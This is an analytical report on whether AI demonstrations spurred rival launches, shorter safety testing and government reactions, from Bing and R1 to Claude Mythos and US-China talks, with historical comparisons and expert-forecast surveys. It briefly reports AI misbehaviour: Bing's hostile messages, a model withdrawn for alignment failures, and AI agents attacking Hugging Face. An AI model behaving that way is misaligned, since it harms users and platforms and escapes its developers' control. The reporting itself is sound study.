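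Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine on February 7, the day after Google announced Bard. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had finished training before it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's popularity therefore can't have sped up the training, though it may have hurried the launch. Ten days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns because longer ones had produced hostile messages or declarations of love to users.

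The Chinese search company Baidu also confirmed on February 7 that it was building a chatbot, Ernie Bot, to rival ChatGPT. Baidu had been working on its own language models since 2019. It showed recorded demonstrations on March 16, but didn't open Ernie Bot to everyone until August 31, nine months after ChatGPT's release, once the Chinese government had approved it.

### American launches after R1 and Kimi K3

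In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its rival model R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, but it had already planned the launch for about that time. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and said that OpenAI planned to release it in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. OpenAI may have brought other products forward.

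The launches after Kimi K3 raise the same difficulty. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Taboga writes that Opus 5 overtook K3 to top the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and that Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Anthropic could not have trained and evaluated a frontier model in eight days, so it must have had Opus 5 nearly ready. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep trained models in reserve to release when a competitor advances. The dates fit this idea, but he says no public evidence confirms it.

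Opus 5 also seems to have been due. According to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16 and Opus 4.8 on May 28, 42 days later. At the same interval, Opus 5 would have come out on July 9, a week before K3. Anthropic released it 57 days after Opus 4.8.

Releases are now so frequent that some will follow a rival's by chance. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and K3's announcement. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. If releases came at random at the 2026 rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the eight days after any given date. Anthropic alone averaged one every 29 days, which gives a 24% chance of an Anthropic release in those eight days. The 63% is probably slightly too low, because Segreto's count leaves out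 Meta's Muse Spark.

Even if K3 hurried Anthropic, the launch of Opus 5 didn't advance the frontier much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic was already selling. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic cut its testing without knowing what launch date it had planned before July 16.

### Anthropic's response to GPT-6 Astra

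OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. A week later, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), which cited three unnamed people familiar with the company as saying that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic declined to comment.

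Anthropic had commercial reasons to respond. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and some potential investors were reconsidering whether it still led the business market. Others thought Astra wasn't a serious threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

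The claim that Anthropic had moved a launch date forward appears in 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the Reuters report, but Reuters did not report it. The article's headline says that Anthropic may release a new model early.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, three days after the report and 19 days after Astra came out. This was probably the model the sources had in mind. METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days of testing before launch, so that access must have begun by about September 8, before Amodei's essay and only five days after Astra came out. Anthropic must therefore have built the model before Astra's release.

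The launch wasn't obviously early either. It came 60 days after Opus 5, a slightly longer gap than the previous one. Astra may still have affected the decision. Anthropic could have been planning to wait until October, for example, or to test the model for longer. One of Reuters' sources said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of its deliberations.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model that roughly matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1, two days before Astra. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found that Opus 5.5 improved on Fable 5.1 moderately, without a sudden jump. The launch therefore did more to threaten OpenAI's sales than to advance the frontier of AI capability. It also didn't clearly breach Amodei's call for a slowdown,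 which was about improving capabilities, but the Reuters report suggests that a company can call for restraint and still feel it has to answer a rival.

A developer under this pressure can still hold a model back. About a week after Opus 5.5 came out, OpenAI offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a developer event. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, OpenAI had withdrawn the model that would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it didn't behave as its developers intended.

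### How long outside testers get

If competition makes developers less careful, they might give outside testers less time with new models. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Earlier, in April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests because of pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient.

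Published figures give a less consistent picture. A Substack writer, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect them from developers' and testers' reports, and advises readers to check the originals. This table shows some of the figures, with METR's test of Opus 5.5 added:

| Model | Release | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
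| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
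| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

METR's testing time rose in 2025 and then fell partway back. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was shorter for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5. Many developers don't publish these figures, so the table may not represent the industry. Still, every testing period in the table is shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most such tests.

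Testers can't always do useful work in so little time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic released that model on February 5, 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model with the shortest test in the table therefore came out on the same day as a rival's. This is only one case, and the two companies may have picked the date independently.

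More frequent releases could also shorten testing, even if no particular demonstration is responsible. The recommended twenty working days of testing take four weeks, and by Segreto's count, Anthropic released a model about every 29 days in the first half of 2026, compared with every 116 days in 2024. Testers would have to work almost continuously to give every Anthropic model the recommended time, and they also have other developers' models to test. Companies may release models more often because of competition, but they have also switched from rare, large releases to frequent, small ones, which may each need less testing.

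Outside testing is also only one part of safety work, and its timing may matter less than it seems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm before release, during training or internal testing. If he is right, a race to finish training is more worrying than a race to launch.

### Whether release dates cluster

February 2026 was an unusually busy month for model releases. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, followed by Z.ai's GLM-5 on February 11 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17. ByteDance and MiniMax released models too. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a synchronized burst around the Lunar New Year, in which each developer launches then because it expects the others to.

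But the paper's evidence is a list of releases, which can't rule out chance. If 23 releases fell at random on the roughly 125 working days in half a year, about two pairs would land on the same day. Launches can also cluster around a holiday without any developer reacting to another, because companies want to reach people when they have time to try a new chatbot.

There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of whether developers' release dates cluster more than chance would predict. The closest is *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which measures how many months typically pass before a developer beats its own best score, across eight developers and 24 benchmarks. That is a good way to exclude trivial updates, but it doesn't test whether one developer's release makes another's more likely.

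A study could start with the release dates that economists have collected. Björkegren lists 47 releases, and Borri and colleagues list 65. Researchers could estimate how likely each developer is to make a release on any given day, based on the time since its last release. They could then check whether this probability rises in the two weeks after a rival's release, allowing for holidays and major conferences.

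Researchers would also have to look at the days before a rival's release, because a developer that hears rumors of a coming launch may try to release first. For example, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reported that people online were speculating in August 2026 that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1. Anthropic released it about two weeks later.

A rival's release can also cause a delay. Reports in January 2026 said DeepSeek would launch its V4 model around the Lunar New Year, but it had not done so by February 23. *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) suggests that V4 may simply have been late, or that DeepSeek preferred to wait because its competitors' new models had raised the standard it had to beat. If some developers hurry and others wait, the average effect on release dates could be close to zero even though every developer is reacting.

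The choice of date matters too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announces a model, when people can use it online, when they can download its weights, and when particular users start using it. Moonshot made K3 available online the day it announced the model and released the weights eleven days later. Opus 5 came out after K3's announcement but before the release of its weights.

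To learn whether research sped up, researchers would also need to know when developers finished training each model and when they first gave it to testers. If a company launches a model sooner after training than usual but finishes training the next one on schedule, it has sped up only the launch.

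## How governments reacted to demonstrations

Governments can respond to a demonstration by spending heavily on a national program, dropping or imposing safety rules, or cutting off a rival's supplies, while companies usually respond with a product of their own. These government decisions can shape a race for years. Officials often say which event prompted a decision, but they may have political reasons for saying so. For two older demonstrations, the atomic bomb and Sputnik, historians can check such statements against internal records.

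### The atomic bomb

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on uranium fission. He found no articles on fission, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

In the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in London obtained a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, which he took as a sign of secret weapons work. Stalin approved a small uranium project that September. Flerov's letter may have helped, but the British report was stronger evidence.

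Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the US first tested it. But knowing about the American project had not persuaded Stalin to spend heavily on a Soviet one. In September 1944 the Soviet project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still complaining to Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, about how little support it had.

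The US bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee with the power to take whatever labor and materials the Soviet bomb project needed. Soviet physicists who had seen the spies' reports learned little from Hiroshima, but their government became willing to spend far more. Even here, the demonstration's effect is hard to isolate, because the war ended that same summer, which freed people and factories, and because the spy Klaus Fuchs would probably have told Moscow about a successful test even if the US had never used the bomb.

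Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published a report by the physicist Henry Smyth on how the American project had worked. It left out the bomb's design but explained which methods of making nuclear material had succeeded. By early 1946, the Soviet Union had printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), stresses how useful the report was, because Beria let only a few people see the spies' documents but could give the report to any engineer.

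The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have done so by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The 1949 device closely followed the design that Fuchs had described. Soviet scientists first tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, in 1951. Espionage may have saved less time than Holloway's estimate suggests, because a shortage of uranium also held the project back. Kurchatov reportedly thought that about 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year.

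These are estimates of the value of knowing how to build a bomb. It is much harder to say how long Stalin would have waited without Hiroshima, because that was a political decision.

The project also took enormous risks. From 1949, its plutonium plant dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied drinking water to people downstream. The Soviet state was careless with people's lives in other industries too, so the race wasn't the only cause, but the pressure to produce plutonium quickly made it worse.

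### Sputnik

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, led President Eisenhower to hurry the Vanguard project, but Vanguard's rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. The US instead used an Army rocket to put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. Sputnik had removed a bureaucratic obstacle more than a technical one, because the Army had flown a version of that rocket in September 1956 and could probably have launched a satellite then if the government had allowed a working final stage.

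Sputnik's effects on budgets and institutions were larger. In 1958 the US created the space agency NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress passed a law to fund education in science and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation rose from \$40 million to \$134 million in one year. Some of this built on earlier plans. The US had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and it made the Atlas intercontinental missile a top priority the same year. Supporters of federal money for schools had tried for years to pass a bill, and after Sputnik they had enough votes to do so.

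The evidence is better for a later Soviet demonstration. In March 1961, President Kennedy put off funding for the Apollo spacecraft. On April 12, Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. On April 20, Kennedy sent his vice president a memo asking whether there was a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", and in May he proposed landing on the Moon. He had another reason to want a success, since an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed the week he wrote the memo. But the memo shows a government changing its mind within days and explaining why, and the public record on AI usually lacks that kind of evidence.

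### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. It beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That July, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018).

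Two professors who advised the Chinese government also made the comparison, The New York Times reported in 2017. They thought AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had affected officials in this way. Go is prestigious in China, and a huge Chinese audience watched the matches.

AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie came only two months before China's 2017 AI plan, too late to have prompted it. The earlier match against Lee Sedol is a more likely cause, but China was already moving toward an AI policy. The government had listed AI among its priorities for the internet economy in July 2015, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had started a study of AI strategy that year. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) places the 2017 plan in this longer series of policies. The plan doesn't mention Go, but it does mention that other leading countries had adopted AI strategies. The White House had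 published reports on AI in late 2016, and these may have influenced Chinese officials as much as AlphaGo did.

AlphaGo probably raised AI's standing with Chinese leaders and may have led them to publish their 2017 national AI plan sooner, but it doesn't seem to have started the policy. Publishing a plan also doesn't necessarily speed up research. More than five years later, Chinese companies were still trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

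The link between a demonstration and a government's response is clearer in South Korea. Two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, the government announced that it would put 1 trillion won (about \$860 million) into AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. But it wasn't clear how much of the money was new.

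### Washington's reaction to DeepSeek R1

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, President Trump said DeepSeek's new model should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. His new administration was going to announce a lot of AI policy in the following months anyway, so the order of events is a poor guide to what R1 caused. Several of the main measures had earlier origins:

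| Measure in 2025 | Date | What came before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, a private plan to spend \$500 billion on data centers | January 21 | Construction at the first site, in Texas, began in 2024 |
| Order to remove barriers to AI development | January 23 | The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's AI order |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app on some government devices | From late January | Nothing specific to DeepSeek |
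| Restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April | Officials had considered this under Biden |
| AI Action Plan | July | No plan yet, but the January 23 order called for one before R1 became famous |

Only the bans on DeepSeek's app were clearly a reaction to DeepSeek, and they were mostly about where users' data went. R1 may also have strengthened the case for restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick complained that Nvidia's chips had helped DeepSeek. But the administration decided a few months later to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. By May 2026, it had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. These decisions suggest that R1 did not frighten Washington into a lasting effort to hold China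 back.

A government report had already advised against restricting open-weight models in July 2024, so DeepSeek may not be the only reason the Action Plan encouraged American companies to release them.

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Anyone making that argument could easily cite the Chinese model R1. But Trump had promised looser rules before the election, so the speech doesn't show that R1 made the US government more willing to accept risk.

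### How Claude Mythos led to more testing

The US government reacted very differently in the spring of 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* describes this as a shift from his hands-off approach, amid growing fear of systems like Mythos.

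Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says Mythos and other powerful models clearly prompted the order. That is the outlet's inference, but other reporting supports it. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross helped lead the response to Mythos and then implemented the order. Some developers had already been giving the government access to their models for years, so the order extended an existing practice.

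Fear of losing a race seems to have weakened this safety measure. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it that day, partly because he didn't want to undermine the US in its competition with China. The draft he rejected would have given the government 90 days with each model, and an earlier draft would have made testing mandatory. The final order rules out licensing.

In practice the government went further than the order. It restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a dispute that lasted weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describing the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". A demonstration therefore led a government hostile to AI regulation to delay releases, at least for a while.

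Something similar had happened in China after ChatGPT. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. ChatGPT may have made these companies hurry to build chatbots, but it also led their government to delay the release of those chatbots. The regulators were mainly concerned about political content, and we can learn little from the delay about whether the models became safer in other ways.

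### China's reaction to Mythos

Chinese reactions to Mythos were mixed. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone. This is classic arms-race reasoning. But Zhou doesn't speak for the government, and his industry would benefit from a national effort to build such a model.

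In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. His first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumors, and he wanted tighter government oversight. The next day, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI safety framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, and the regulator must have been working on it before Chen's article appeared.

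Chinese officials have also considered restricting AI exports. A ChinaTalk article cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators might limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits could leave foreign developers with fewer Chinese open-weight models to build on.

### The slowdown that both governments rejected

On September 13, 2026, a day after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an AI slowdown, Trump said the US was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. He later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

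Trump put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most gaps researchers have measured between public models. In the simplest formal models of a race, a wide lead gives the leader room to be careful. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

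China's foreign ministry also objected to the American companies' call, warning of "fear-mongering". The blogger Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as writing that the proposal was meant to curb China's AI development. This suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead over China and supported restrictions on chip exports, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*.

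Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause that month, but he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the US was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks". By the end of a summit in Washington on September 25, the US and China had set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which are almost identical. The statements commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither limits what anyone may build.

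Before the summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". President Xi Jinping instead said AI must always remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans to be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

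The rivalry continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centers (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), although Xi had called for more cooperation on AI safety.

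The agreements weren't entirely new. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some contact would probably have continued without Mythos.

### What officials said had changed their minds

During talks in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from misusing the strongest AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned Mythos and said he expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. He also thought China was willing to talk only because the US was ahead. If he is right, American demonstrations helped bring about the talks by making that lead visible. His explanation favors the US, however, and Chinese officials might give a different one.

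In September Bessent referred to an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as saying that the responsibility lay with OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". He was arguing that developers should be liable for what their models do. But the dangers he wanted to discuss with China, which included uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state, closely matched the incident.

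An incident like this can be more persuasive than a capability demonstration, even though nobody meant to show anything. OpenAI also revealed that September that its model had solved a famous mathematical problem, but Bessent and Chen both talked about hacking. Officials seem to respond most to capabilities that could damage something they are responsible for.

Trump didn't say which event had led him to accept guardrails in November. KJZZ pointed to a series of technology outages that had embarrassed the administration. The Wall Street Journal attributed the outages to patches for security flaws that AI had found. The top US intelligence official blamed separate maintenance and technical changes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. Both explanations could be right, because installing a patch is maintenance. But Trump had just lost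 the midterm elections and wanted results from his trip, so the outages may have had little influence on his decision.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

The bombing of Hiroshima was enough to convince governments that atomic bombs worked. AI demonstrations are much more frequent. According to NDTV, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and the main American developers launched or updated at least ten. A government can't start a new national program in response to each one. Most releases probably have no effect on governments, and R1 and Mythos are unusual because officials reacted to them by name.

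R1 and Mythos also surprised officials in different ways. OpenAI's o1 had already shown what a reasoning model could do, so R1 surprised Washington by showing that a Chinese company could make one cheaply. Mythos was an American model, and it surprised officials with what it could do to American banks. This may be why R1 led to talk of competition and Mythos to talk of testing.

AI demonstrations are also partly advertising, so when a company describes its own product as dangerously powerful, a president can reasonably wonder whether it is exaggerating to impress investors. Stalin had no reason to suspect the US of this. The technology investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would handicap newer rivals. Mythos was harder to dismiss because software companies could check the flaws it had found, and had to fix them.

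A foreign government can also buy access to many AI models, or download one that is only months behind the frontier, which it could not do with nuclear weapons. Zhou's comparison with nuclear weapons therefore fits best when a developer demonstrates a model but withholds it from most of the world, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Releasing such a model would give other countries less reason to build their own, but would also give more people the capability.

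The comparison with nuclear weapons is more encouraging on cooperation. The US and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents five months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

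## What forecasters and surveyed experts expected

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to predict how the launch would affect the AI race. It described the exercise in a single paragraph of the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model. No other developer has reported making such a forecast.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercialization of GPT-4's launch would affect "concrete indicators" of what it called acceleration risk. The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3's.

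OpenAI itself wrote that the effectiveness of quiet communication "can be limited, in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned", and that it had learned this from recent launches. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description, because OpenAI presented it as a "research preview" and users publicized it, as early users of GPT-3 had done. If users create most of the publicity, a developer can't avoid attention just by toning down its announcement.

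OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, about seven months after it finished training the model. It said that worry about acceleration was one reason it had spent six months on safety work first. The forecasters had considered a further six-month delay, until around September. OpenAI didn't explain why it decided against this. The launch wasn't especially quiet either, since OpenAI streamed a live demonstration the same day.

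OpenAI never published the questions, the forecasters' probabilities or any later scoring of their answers, so the result is hard to use. Suppose the forecasters saw a 60% chance that a rival would match GPT-4 by the end of 2023 if GPT-4 launched in March. OpenAI's summary would fit a forecast that a September launch would lower the chance to 55%, which would hardly justify six months of lost sales, but it would also fit a drop to 15%, which would make the case for waiting much stronger.

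It's also unclear which harm the forecasters expected a delay to reduce. OpenAI used "acceleration risk" to cover falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI, and a delay could reduce one of these without affecting the others.

OpenAI didn't say when the exercise took place, which also matters because forecasters who answered before ChatGPT came out couldn't have known how far the race would have advanced by March, when Google, Baidu and Anthropic all had chatbots on the way. Holding GPT-4 back at that point would probably have slowed rivals less than in a quieter year.

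Nobody could fully score the forecasts even if OpenAI published everything, because only one of the possible launches took place. Forecasting competitions score predictions about what actually happens, so a good record in them is limited evidence of skill at comparing possible launches. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental".

OpenAI also analyzed how GPT-4 might affect other countries and concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand there for competing products. That demand didn't start with GPT-4, since Baidu was already building its rival to ChatGPT.

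### Researchers' forecasts before and after ChatGPT

If demonstrations change what experts think is possible, their forecasts should move afterward. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the results.

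The researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. This table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
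| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts calculated these dates by asking each researcher for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a curve to each researcher's answers, averaging the curves and finding where the average reached 50%. The dates therefore aren't the answers of a typical respondent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

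The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the first two surveys. In the six years before that, it had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though OpenAI published GPT-3 in that time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019 and found that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could have been chance.

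Two surveys 14 months apart are not enough to establish how much of the 13-year shift in forecasts was due to ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues list many other events between the surveys, including the releases of GPT-4, Bard and two versions of Claude, two widely publicized open letters about AI safety and the first moves toward regulation. Researchers may also have been slow to notice years of steady progress, then revised their forecasts all at once.

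The change doesn't seem to come from how AI Impacts ran the surveys. It drew the 2022 sample from two conferences and the 2023 sample from six publication venues, but in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 responded, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this affected the results much.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts weighted the two versions equally in both surveys, so the wording doesn't explain the change from 2022, and even 34 years is less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. The 2023 dates for occupations were also about 70 years later than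 those for tasks, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. People whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't have firm views about the 2040s, so a shift of 13 years may not reflect a big change in what they believe about AI.

Their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, 21 were expected earlier than before and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move. But a researcher deciding what to work on next year is more likely to act on these changes than on a new date for the automation of all human work.

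ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made researchers much more worried. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, though only 149 people answered that question in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% of researchers surveyed before ChatGPT's release wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The figure was 70% in 2023. The median estimate of the risk rose to 10% in the December 2024 survey.

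### An earlier date is not the same as acceleration

A researcher who changed a forecast from 2060 to 2047 after ChatGPT's release may expect ChatGPT to attract money that brings the date forward, or may think AI was always going to arrive around 2047 and that the earlier forecast was wrong. Only the first is a belief in acceleration, and the published dates don't separate the two.

AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if the field had received only half as much of various inputs. They thought slower declines in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have mattered least, with funding in between. If they were right, a demonstration that leads to more spending on computing would speed up progress more than one that draws more people into the field. But suspiciously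 many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

The researchers also disagreed about whether faster progress would be bad. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% chose the current speed. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they weren't considering the extra danger from companies trying to overtake each other.

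### The newest forecasts

The best recent estimates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April 20 to May 11, 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

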